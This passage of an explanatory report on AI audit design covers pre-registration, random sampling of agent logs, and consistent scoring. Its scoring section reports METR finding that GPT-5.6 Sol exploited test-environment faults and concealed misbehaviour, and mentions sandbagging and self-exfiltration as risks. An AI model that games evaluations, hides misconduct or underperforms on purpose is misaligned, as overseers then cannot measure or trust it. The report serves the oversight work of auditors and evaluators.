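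Gringras's log has nine entries. Four record points that the final study carried out as registered, and the other five record departures. Gringras added a sixth model, replaced the main statistical model, restricted the main analysis to shorter contexts and ran far fewer alternative analyses than planned. A configuration error also halved the registered length limit for answers given through a harness.

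The error may have affected one of the findings. Through the provider where the shorter limit applied, 3.0% of Gemini's multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 0.6% through two others. Without Gemini, the drop under the tool-using harness shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 points and is no longer statistically significant. Because Gringras published the log and this extra analysis, readers can see that truncated answers may explain part of the drop. But the log has no column for when each change happened or whether the results were known by then.

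Gringras did not fully follow the registered plan for a second experiment. The experiment was supposed to use new questions, but all 600 also appeared in the main study, and Gringras did not run the registered statistical tests. The paper therefore presents those results as descriptive. Because the predictions were registered, readers can also see which ones failed. The data confirmed only one of the four predictions about particular benchmarks, that the critic would reduce sycophancy.

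### Pre-registration in medicine

Medicine has used registration for much longer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of ways to prevent or treat cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did.

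A plausible explanation is that, before registration, researchers could measure several outcomes and call the most successful one the main outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so many of them could have reported a success if researchers had still been free to choose the main outcome afterwards. But other things also changed between the two periods the study compares. Ordinary care improved, for example, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The drop from 57% to 8% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of registration.

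Registration also works poorly when nobody checks the final report against it. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. They found discrepancies in 58 and wrote to the journal about each, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. The trials reported 76% of their registered main outcomes correctly and added an average of about five undeclared outcomes each. An AI audit needs somebody to make the same comparison, preferably before publication and with the authority to demand corrections.

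Experience with medical trials is an imperfect guide to AI audits because the incentives differ. A drug company usually hopes to find an effect, and registration makes it harder to pick out a lucky one. An AI developer usually hopes that an audit will find nothing, and weak elicitation can produce that result without anyone switching outcomes. A protocol that fixes the outcomes but not the minimum elicitation effort therefore doesn't prevent the easier way of getting a favourable result.

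### How tightly existing documents bind the evaluator

Published standards differ in whether they govern the test, the report or the organisation that carries out the audit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the exact model version, active safeguards, resource limits and number of runs, with separate requirements for minimum and full credit. For full credit, a report must also state what results would have overturned its conclusion and whether the evaluators registered that interpretation beforehand. STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so an evaluator who makes a weak attempt at elicitation can still score well by describing it fully.

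Evaluation Cards are even less strict. Reuel and colleagues describe them as permissive rather than prescriptive, and leave it to pre-registration systems to handle commitments made before an evaluation is run.

The American standards agency NIST has written voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the initial public draft of January 2026, which covers setting objectives, running the evaluation and reporting the results. The comment period ended on March 31, and the International Network's guidance in July still built on the draft.

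ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation, writes audit criteria that an AI system or its operator either meets or fails. Auditors cannot give a middle grade, but they still have to use judgment if a criterion asks whether a document is "adequate". ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems, covering matters such as auditors' competence and impartiality. It does not prescribe how to test a model.

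| Document | What it constrains | What the evaluator can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| ForHumanity's criteria | The verdict on each criterion, as pass or fail | How to interpret broad terms and weigh the evidence |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | The contents of the report | The whole test, provided the report describes it |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | The format of published results | The test, and which fields to complete |
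| AI 800-2 (NIST) | Nothing by obligation; it recommends practices | Whether and how to follow each practice |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification body | How to test a model |

None of these documents would set the specimen's figures of 50 million tokens or 30 attempts, but a contract could. Carro and colleagues suggest that their protocol might serve as the requirements for such a contract.

### Minimum effort and further elicitation

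Evaluators may object that a fixed setup understates what a model can do. OpenAI reports that in its cyber tests, GPT-5.5 performed better on long tasks when the harness condensed earlier parts of the session to keep the relevant details available. A protocol that specified a harness without this feature would have understated the model's ability.

The objection is sound for claims about the most a model can do, but weaker for comparisons between systems. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible setup when testing the limits of a model's ability, and the same tasks, scoring and budget for every system when comparing them. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup so that their scores remained comparable.

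An audit can serve both purposes by fixing a minimum and letting the evaluator add to it. OpenAI already asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. This makes sense as a minimum because Codex resembles what customers use. But the developer is then supplying part of the test equipment, so the evaluator should be free to use another harness as well.

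The evaluator would complete the registered test first, then try better prompts, more tokens or a new harness, and report both results. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also gets more resources and keeps the best of five answers. Each row lists the conditions, so a reader can compare the first score with those of other models and use the last to judge the danger.

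During the extra work, the evaluator should tune only on the practice tasks and log the time and tokens spent. A higher score should raise the estimate of what the model can do, but a lower one should not replace the registered result. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI advises evaluators to call the result a lower bound.

OpenAI warns that testing with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe an attack on a model's safeguards would be. It suggests reporting the expected cost of each success where possible. If an attempt costs $500 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $25,000 on average, which may be too expensive for a teenager but trivial for a criminal gang. The claim clause therefore needs to specify the type of attacker.

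## Selecting what to inspect at random

The specimen protocol reserves 10 of its 40 simulated networks for the final test but has no rule for choosing them. Someone who wanted the model to look harmless could reserve the ten best-defended networks for the test and still follow every clause. Choosing the ten at random prevents this, and auditors can select many other things to inspect in the same way.

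### What to draw, and from which list

| What the auditor draws | List needed | What the draw makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Every task in the pool | Choosing tasks that suit one side |
| Model versions saved during training | The developer's record of every save | Submitting only the best-behaved version |
| Logged sessions of internal use | The full log, including failed and abandoned sessions | Showing only tidy records |
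| Inspection dates | Every working day in the audit period | Preparing for a known visit |
| The evaluator | Qualified organisations without a conflict of interest | Picking a lenient one |

A developer that knows which 500 sessions an auditor will read can check those 500 and prepare an explanation for anything awkward. If it doesn't know, it has to keep the whole log in order or risk the auditor finding a problem it hasn't prepared for.

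Drawing sessions at random also lets the auditor estimate the failure rate in the sessions nobody read. If 15 of 500 randomly drawn sessions broke the developer's own rules, the best estimate for the whole log is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7% to 4.9%. If the auditor had picked the 500 because they looked interesting, the auditor could infer little about the rest of the log from the same 15 failures.

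The benefits of random selection depend on a complete list, because a session missing from the log cannot be selected. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with a separate record, such as the computing time that each team used. Before the draw, the developer should commit to a numbered list, for instance by publishing its hash. A program that both sides agreed on beforehand can then select the sample using a public random number that nobody could have known when the developer committed to the list, such as the result of a later national lottery. Anyone with the list can repeat the draw, and neither side can keep drawing until it gets a convenient sample.

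Random sampling is easier to introduce than surprise visits. The International Network already advises evaluators to check an AI judge on a representative sample of answers, which is usually drawn at random. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, reserve surprise visits for their highest assurance level.

### The chance of finding at least one bad case

Suppose a log contains *N* sessions, of which *d* are bad, and the auditor reads *n* of them. C(*a*, *b*) stands for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, and C(*N* − *d*, *n*) of them contain no bad session at all. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

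1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

If 20 of 10,000 sessions are bad, a random sample of 500 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 1,400 has about a 95% chance. For a sample of *n* sessions from *N*, of which *d* are bad, a good approximation of this probability is 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*, since each bad session has a 1 − *n*/*N* chance of being left out of the sample. For the sample of 500, this gives 1 − 0.95²⁰, which is also about 64%.

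Sampling works badly when bad cases are very rare. If only one of 10,000 sessions is bad, an auditor who reads 500 has a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to read 9,500 for a 95% chance. If ten of ten million sessions are bad, a sample of 500 would find one in about one of every 2,000 audits, and the auditor would have to read nearly 2.6 million sessions for a 95% chance. For an event so serious that one case matters, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, an automatic check on every session makes more sense than a sample.

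A clean sample also doesn't rule out problems in the rest of the log. If an auditor reads 500 of the 10,000 sessions and finds nothing wrong, the log could still contain up to 58 bad ones at the usual 95% confidence level.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every bad session they read. If auditors miss one in five, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 500 sessions drops from 64% to about 56%. The formula also assumes that the auditor draws sessions individually. Drawing 18 days of the year and reading every session from those days may be more convenient, and gives roughly 500 sessions if use is steady. But if all 20 bad sessions happened on the same day, the chance of finding any is only about 5%.

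Reading 1,400 sessions at five minutes each would take about 15 working days. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had 18 working days between them. The records of long-running AI agents can take far more than five minutes each to read.

### How nuclear inspectors set their sample sizes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same arithmetic to check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. A state declares what it holds, and inspectors count and measure a sample of the items to verify the declaration.

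The agency starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also aims to detect a diversion within a set time, which is about one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before anyone could use it in a bomb.

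The significant quantity determines *d*. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wanted 8 kg would have to empty eight of them. If β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, the sample size is approximately

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*)).

Inspectors need to check about 50 cans for a 90% chance of detection (β = 0.1), but only six for a 20% chance. The agency's traditional criteria used both levels, generally with the higher one for more sensitive material. Even a low chance of detection may deter a state that has a lot to lose if caught.

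A state could also take 40 g from each of the 200 cans. No can would then be empty, so inspectors have to measure some cans precisely as well as check many roughly. An auditor of AI logs similarly has to read many sessions quickly for gross violations and a few closely for subtle ones.

AI auditors have no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity. Before they can calculate a sample size, someone has to decide whether the audit should detect one bad session in a hundred or one in a million, and with what confidence.

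The IAEA also randomises the timing of some visits. At certain plants that make reactor fuel, inspectors arrive at short notice on dates the operator can't predict. The operator regularly files declarations of its stock and shipments in an electronic "mailbox" and cannot alter them later, so it commits to its figures before it knows whether an inspector will come to check them. An AI developer could do the same by filing a hash of each day's logs with a third party.

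### The dispute over plans for each state

For many years the IAEA set the same inspection goals for the same types of facility and material in every country. This treated states alike, but it directed a lot of effort to countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Japan and Canada. Inspections also concentrated on declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities the agency had been checking.

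The agency gradually moved towards a separate plan for each state. Its analysts work out how that state could obtain material for a weapon, and concentrate inspections on the most plausible routes. Supporters argued that a state could learn a uniform schedule and work around it, and that repeatedly counting the same fuel rods was a poor use of inspectors' time.

Russia and several other members objected strongly between 2012 and 2014. They feared that the agency would treat two states with similar facilities differently because of an analyst's opinion, or because of intelligence from a rival government. In 2014 the agency's secretariat set out the factors it would consider, including the state's nuclear industry, its legal agreements and its record of cooperation. It also assured members that the plans created no new obligations.

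The compromise restricts the reasons for a decision more than the decision itself. Two analysts can look at the same factors and reach different plans, but they must justify them in the same terms. Detected diversions are so rare that counting them would not show which system works better. Pollution is easier to measure, and researchers studying it have been able to compare random inspections with ones that officials chose.

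### Random inspections in Gujarat

The threefold advantage of discretionary over random inspections, mentioned earlier, comes from an experiment Duflo and colleagues ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator between 2009 and 2011. The regulator was short of staff and, in the year before the experiment, had inspected the most polluting categories of plant about half as often as the rules required.

Half of the 960 plants in the experiment were inspected as before, while the other half got extra inspections on a random schedule. Duflo and colleagues guaranteed each plant in the second group one inspection in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. A plant that had just been inspected could not count on being left alone until the next year. Inspections in this group more than doubled.

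The officials who decided on warnings and penalties did not know which group a plant belonged to. At the end, a separate survey measured pollution at the plants without passing the results to the regulator. In *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that about 61% of the readings in the comparison group were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised this by 3.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The share of readings below twice the limit rose by 1.4 points, and the share below five times the limit hardly changed. Neither change was statistically significant. Any improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from plants that were already close to complying.

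The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues suspected that poor targeting explained the weak effect. The experiment alone could not confirm this, because it increased the number of inspections and removed the regulator's choice of plants at the same time, so they used a model to separate the two.

In the model, a plant runs its pollution-control equipment if

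*c* < *I* × (*V* − *V*′),

where *c* is the cost of running it and *I* is the number of inspections the plant expects. *V* is the expected penalty after an inspection if the plant is dirty, and *V*′ is the expected penalty if it is clean. To take invented figures, suppose the equipment costs $2,000 a year to run and a clean plant saves $500 in penalties per inspection. Two inspections would not make it worth running, but ten would. Spreading inspections evenly can therefore leave every plant just below the point at which it would change its behaviour.

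Gujarat's regulator instead concentrated its inspections on the plants it believed to be dirtiest. According to the model, those plants might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants could expect less than one. The dirtiest plants also had the most pollution to remove, and in the simulations, targeting them produced the threefold advantage.

The regulator achieved this with poor information. The estimates in the supplement imply that it could observe less than 2% of the variation in pollution that the model's other variables left unexplained. But it did know something that its files didn't contain. Plants in the comparison group averaged 1.4 inspections in the year after the survey, and the heaviest polluters among them got about 0.7 more than similar plants that complied. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the regulator's own recent readings. Inspectors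 may have noticed signs of trouble that nobody wrote down.

The threefold figure comes from a simulation that assumes the regulator targets inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. A regulator that used its freedom to spare well-connected plants would do worse. The officials choosing which plants to visit also had years of experience with similar plants. An AI auditor choosing among a new model's sessions has much less to go on, so choosing at random loses less. Even so, the experiment is a serious reason not to assign every inspection at random.

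### What random inspections taught workplace regulators

Random inspections worked better in California, where the state's safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The margins of error are wide, and the true fall in injuries could be as small as 2%. The researchers found no evidence of harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

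Random selection also made the effect measurable. Levine (2012), in congressional testimony, explained that many inspections target workplaces with recent accidents or safety complaints. Injury rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit inspectors with an improvement that would have happened without them. Companies' own injury logs can bias the comparison in the other direction, because inspectors often demand better record-keeping, which raises the number of recorded injuries. The researchers therefore used workers' compensation claims instead. An AI developer may likewise report more incidents after an audit because its logging has improved.

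Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but the U.S. Department of Labor, in a review, rated its causal evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the inspecting agency had drawn the firms, so they built their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit the firms on their list, and some firms in the comparison group may have been drawn but never inspected. An AI auditor can avoid both problems by keeping the original list, recording every case drawn and explaining why any were not examined.

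Levine notes that the study also did not measure deterrence, the effect that the threat of inspection has on firms that are never inspected. If those firms became safer too because they might be next, comparing them with inspected firms would understate the programme's benefit.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study of the federal safety agency, OSHA, again found that inspections help. Using a programme that had allocated some inspections at random, it estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using machine learning to pick the workplaces where a visit would help most. Picking those with the highest predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well.

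In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the three researchers write that OSHA tends to prioritise workplaces with bad records, but that a bad record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is dangerous now or that its managers would respond to a visit. They put the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, but acknowledge that an opaque algorithm raises concerns about transparency and fairness.

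These gains are predictions, since OSHA did not run the alternative programmes. But the study suggests that a regulator can combine chance and judgment by using random inspections as evidence about where inspections work, then targeting later ones accordingly. In Gujarat the targeting depended on what officials happened to know. A regulator can instead write down a formula based on the results of random inspections before the next round, and outsiders can check it.

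### Drawing the inspector as well as the firm

In 2015 China's central government told agencies that supervise businesses to draw firms and inspectors at random from separate lists, and to publish the results. Officials call this "double random, one public". The reform aimed to limit officials' opportunities to harass firms or do them favours, and to reduce the number of visits.

Selecting firms at random stops an official from singling out a particular business, and assigning inspectors at random makes it harder for a business to win over its inspector in advance. Agencies still need a written list of what to check, because random selection doesn't control what the inspector does on arrival.

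The Chinese system is only partly random. Agencies can still act on complaints and supervise high-risk fields such as medicines more closely, and later policy lets them inspect firms with poor compliance ratings more often. The system's scale shows that large bureaucracies can run such lotteries, but it isn't evidence that the lotteries improve compliance.

A double draw would be harder to arrange for AI audits because so few evaluators are qualified. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risks, a developer can stay on good terms with all three. The draw may also pick one that has no staff available. Drawing individual reviewers from a shared pool might be more practical for tasks such as scoring transcripts. Randomly assigning whole audit firms works best alongside independent checks on their reports and changes to how they are paid.

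### A random minimum plus targeted cases

The evidence favours combining random selection with the evaluator's own judgement. Choosing a minimum number of cases at random gives every case some chance of selection and produces an estimate for the full set. The evaluator can use the remaining time to inspect the cases that look most suspicious. The evaluator needs to report the two sets of results separately, because a rate calculated from both together would be meaningless.

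Suppose an evaluator reads 400 sessions drawn at random from a log of 10,000, plus 300 others that looked suspicious, and finds 2 bad sessions in the random group and 30 in the suspicious group. The random sample gives a rate of 0.5%, or about 50 bad sessions in the whole log, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to about 180. The evaluator has already found 32, so the total must be at least that. Combining the two groups would give 32 bad sessions out of 700, or 4.6%, which implies about 460 in the whole log. That estimate is biased upward because the evaluator chose the 300 sessions for looking suspicious.

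The report should therefore give the estimate from the random sample and list the targeted findings as individual cases. One of the 30 bad sessions could be serious enough to stop a release even if the overall rate is low.

An evaluator who can express suspicion as a written rule can use both groups in the estimate. The rule might pick out every session in which the model tried to reach the internet. Suppose 1,000 sessions meet it and 9,000 do not, and the evaluator draws 300 at random from the first group and 400 from the second. Each group's failure rate then applies to the whole of that group:

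1,000 × 30/300 + 9,000 × 2/400 = 100 + 45 = 145 bad sessions.

The counts are the same as before, but the estimate is nearly three times as high. The 30 bad sessions now come from a random draw within their group, so they also represent sessions that nobody read. This method, called stratified sampling, lets evaluators focus most of their effort where problems are likely and still produce an estimate for all sessions.

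The share of cases to draw at random depends on how well the evaluator can already predict where problems are. For a new kind of model with no track record, it would be sensible to draw half or more at random. After several audits, the evaluator can use the results to improve the targeting and reduce the random share, though never to zero, because models change and the old warning signs may stop working. The protocol should fix the size of the random sample before the audit starts, because reading hundreds of ordinary sessions is dull, and an evaluator who is short of time and has a suspicious log to examine will be tempted to skip it.

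## Scoring results consistently and handling invalid test runs

After an evaluator runs the tests or samples sessions, somebody has to score each record. One attempt in the specimen cyber test could produce thousands of lines of commands, output and written reasoning, which the evaluator reduces to a success or a failure. This requires a rubric that defines success and a judge to apply it. The evaluator also has to decide how far the judge may depart from the rubric when it fits a case badly, and which runs count.

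The simplest way to score a run is with a program, which could check whether the model created a file that only an administrator of the simulated network can create. The program would score the same run the same way every time, but its result wouldn't show whether the model got past the network's defences or exploited a fault in the simulation.

### One set of runs, three results

METR mainly measures a model by its "50% time horizon". It times skilled people on software tasks, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs on each of more than a hundred tasks.

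When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it handled those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
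|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated; far beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cases of cheating. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts the cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 40% if they leave those runs out. The 20% figure is right only if the model would have failed all five of those attempts without cheating, and the 70% figure only if it would have succeeded in all five. If reviewers have found all the cheating, the honest success rate for the ten attempts is between 20% and 70%.

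Leaving the runs out assumes that the five disputed attempts would have gone like the other five, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Leaving runs out also removes a task from the analysis entirely if the model cheats on every attempt at it. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way.

Under its standard rule, METR could have reported only the 11.3-hour figure, but it published all three and called none of them a robust measurement. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the estimates and much of the interval around the third are above that limit. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

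The standard rule settled how to score the disputed runs, but METR still had to use judgment to reach its verdict on the model. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This may well be right, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a score, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

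The drop in GPT-5.4's estimate from about 13 hours to about 6 is easier to interpret because both figures fall within METR's reliable range. The higher estimate came from a first pass, before human reviewers disqualified successes that depended on exploiting flaws in the tests. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions.

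### Deciding which runs count

Reviewers can only disqualify runs in which they find cheating. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. Unflagged runs keep their original scores, so it would be sensible to also review a random sample of the unflagged successes to estimate how much cheating went undetected.

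Reviewers also need to check failures. If they look only for undeserved successes, their corrections can only lower the score, even though some failures may come from a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. In a January update to its task suite, METR (2026) changed or removed tasks mainly because they had confusing descriptions, were easy to exploit or had scoring errors.

OpenAI lists the first five problems in the table below as threats to a valid result. The treatments are suggestions for a protocol that tests capabilities.

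| Problem | Usual effect on the score | Treatment to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Too high | Count as failure in the main result; also show the result with these runs as successes and without them |
| Refusal | Too low | Rerun on a version without safeguards, or report the number and do not treat refusals as inability |
| Answer available from training data or the internet | Too high | Replace the task, and show the score with and without it |
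| Broken task | Usually too low | Repair it and rerun every attempt, including the successes |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Keep the score but call it a lower bound, and report the evidence |
| Crash or wrong model version | Either | Discard and rerun, whatever the result |

How to treat a refusal or an exploit of the test software depends on the claim being tested. In a test of safeguards, a refusal is a valid result and usually the one the developer wants. In a cyber test, a model that exploits the test software has shown some hacking skill, though perhaps not the skill the task was meant to measure. The claim clause should specify how to treat such runs before anyone sees one.

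Disqualified runs can also be evidence about a model's behaviour. METR treated Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour as findings about the model. It was partly reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had detected such incidents and that the company had shared them. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry that they had learned to evade detection. An evaluator who left invalid runs out of the report would hide this information.

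### How far the judge may depart from the rubric

A program cannot check the answers to many audit questions, such as whether a written attack plan would work. An AI judge can score thousands of these answers cheaply, but it may give the same answer a different score the next time.

In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Epstein (2026) measured how much this depends on the judge's freedom. The methods come from wargaming, in which referees have used both fixed tables and their own judgment since the nineteenth century. The study used a game based on the Hugging Face breach. Scripted players proposed actions, each with a claimed chance of success and a list of arguments for and against. A referee set a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded.

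Epstein took 378 actions from nine games and had different referees rule on them again using the original die rolls, so any change in outcome came from the referee. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged all the actions at least twice under two of the methods. The ranges below are for those two judges.

| Method | Who sets the target | Outcomes that differ from the fixed rule | Outcomes that change when the same judge rules again |
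|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A formula based on the player's claimed odds | None, by definition | None |
| Adjustable rule | An AI judge, starting from the formula and giving reasons for changes | 4.8–5.0% | 2.9–6.1% |
| Free judgment | An AI judge, without the formula | 11.6–12.4% | 13.5–15.9% |
| Panel | The median view of four AI judges, each ruling freely | 10.6% | Not tested |

In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the formula, the target was 9 and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini, judging freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

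AI judges score much more consistently when they start from a formula, though Epstein acknowledges that some improvement is unsurprising. Free judgment raised the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun by 13 percentage points for Opus and 7.4 for Gemini. Swapping one judge for the other changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than the judges' own inconsistency would explain, and nine games are too few to confirm that gap. The choice of AI judge may therefore matter less than whether the judge starts from a formula or simply gives an overall grade.

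A rule that allows adjustments can still leave the judge a lot of discretion. Under the same instructions, Gemini kept the formula's target in 92.9% of rulings and Opus in only 16.4%. A protocol that allows adjustments should therefore limit their size, require a written reason for each, and have the evaluator report how often the judge made one.

Similar pass rates can hide these differences between the two methods. The panel reversed 40 of the fixed rule's outcomes, changing 24 failures to successes and 16 successes to failures, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279.

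Conclusions that depended on more rulings also held up better. One finding from the original game depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every judge's first run. Another depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed under four of the six AI referees and in every rerun. The specimen cyber protocol is even more sensitive to individual rulings, because one captured network refutes the claim, so a single ruling could decide the audit.

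Epstein studied a game rather than an audit, and describes the application to AI evaluations as an argument that still needs testing. The experiment covers one scenario and repeats the rulings of two judges. The reruns took place six weeks after the original rulings, so changes to the models could explain some of the differences. Epstein also founded a consultancy that runs wargames and could profit from wider use of these methods.

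The experiment also cannot show which rulings were correct, because the game has no correct answers. The fixed rule was perfectly consistent, but it based the target on the player's own claim. A player claiming a 60% chance faced a target of 9, while one claiming 95% faced a target of 2, so players could make success easier by exaggerating.

### What food inspectors show about human judges

The evidence from food hygiene comes from inspections of real businesses, and the samples are much larger. In 2014, King County, Washington, began a randomised trial of peer review among its food inspectors. Half of the inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague, according to the researchers, quoted in Notice & Comment's *Physician, Review Thyself!*. The paired inspectors took turns leading inspections but scored the violations independently. The researchers then used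 the disagreements to choose topics for training.

Inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time, according to Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016). This is not necessarily worse than the result for Epstein's AI judges, because an inspection covers about 50 items. If one difference was enough to count as a disagreement, inspectors with a 1.8% chance of differing on each item, independently of the others, would disagree about 60% of the time.

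*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) measured the effect of peer review using more than 28,000 inspections that people in both groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations, and it appeared to reduce the differences between them. According to *Stanford Lawyer*, the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so they moved closer to their stricter colleagues. King County then made peer review standard practice. The trial is good evidence that comparing independent scores can change how people judge, although closer agreement doesn't prove that the stricter inspectors were right.

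A more detailed form had less effect. In *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018) examined a restaurant inspection score sheet that King County introduced in 2005. It required inspectors to mark each critical item as in or out of compliance, but they still recorded other violations from memory. The study compared 15 items whose meaning had not changed, using 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors between 2001 and 2009. The items still recorded from memory helped separate the checklist's effect from general changes in restaurants or enforcement.

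They found no detectable effect on how often inspectors cited violations. For a typical item, the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.3% to 0.7%, which rules out a large benefit. They also found no evidence that the checklist reduced differences between inspectors. By contrast, inspectors cited a staff-training requirement more often after the county reclassified it as critical and moved it near the top of the form. The rate rose from 7.5% to 11% of inspections, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the change accounted for a 2.1% increase. Of the three items the county reclassified as critical, only this one was among the 15 the researchers compared, so the size of the effect may not apply to others.

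Jin and Lee's *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance* found that a handheld device reminding Florida's restaurant inspectors of 1,000 potential violations led them to detect 11% more violations. The device may have changed how inspectors worked in other ways, whereas the King County study isolated the effect of the form's format. For an AI audit, a short rubric that puts the decisive criteria first, followed by practice on cases that judges score differently, is therefore a stronger safeguard than a long rubric.

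Inspectors' schedules also affect the scores they give. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with worse compliance. The sample covered 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors at 3,399 establishments in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, according to Food Safety Magazine. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that the number of violations cited fell by 3.2% with each further inspection in the day, which would add up to about 9% fewer at the fourth inspection than at the first. Inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations on visits that might extend their shift.

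People who read hundreds of AI transcripts may show similar effects, although the sizes could differ. Randomising the order of the transcripts stops one model or task from always coming last. Limiting how many transcripts a person scores in a day is also sensible. An AI judge doesn't get tired, but its earlier rulings could influence later ones, so evaluators can start a new session for each transcript.

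### Measuring agreement between judges

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs to which two judges give the same score. This can be misleading if successes are rare, because two judges who mark nearly everything as a failure will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same overall success rate but gave out scores at random.

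Suppose two judges score the same 100 attempts.

| | Judge B: success | Judge B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: success** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Judge A: failure** | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 90 of the 100 attempts, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.90. By chance, both would say "success" in 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% of cases and "failure" in 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2%, so the expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.804. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. The judges agree on only six successes, even though their totals of 10 and 12 are close.

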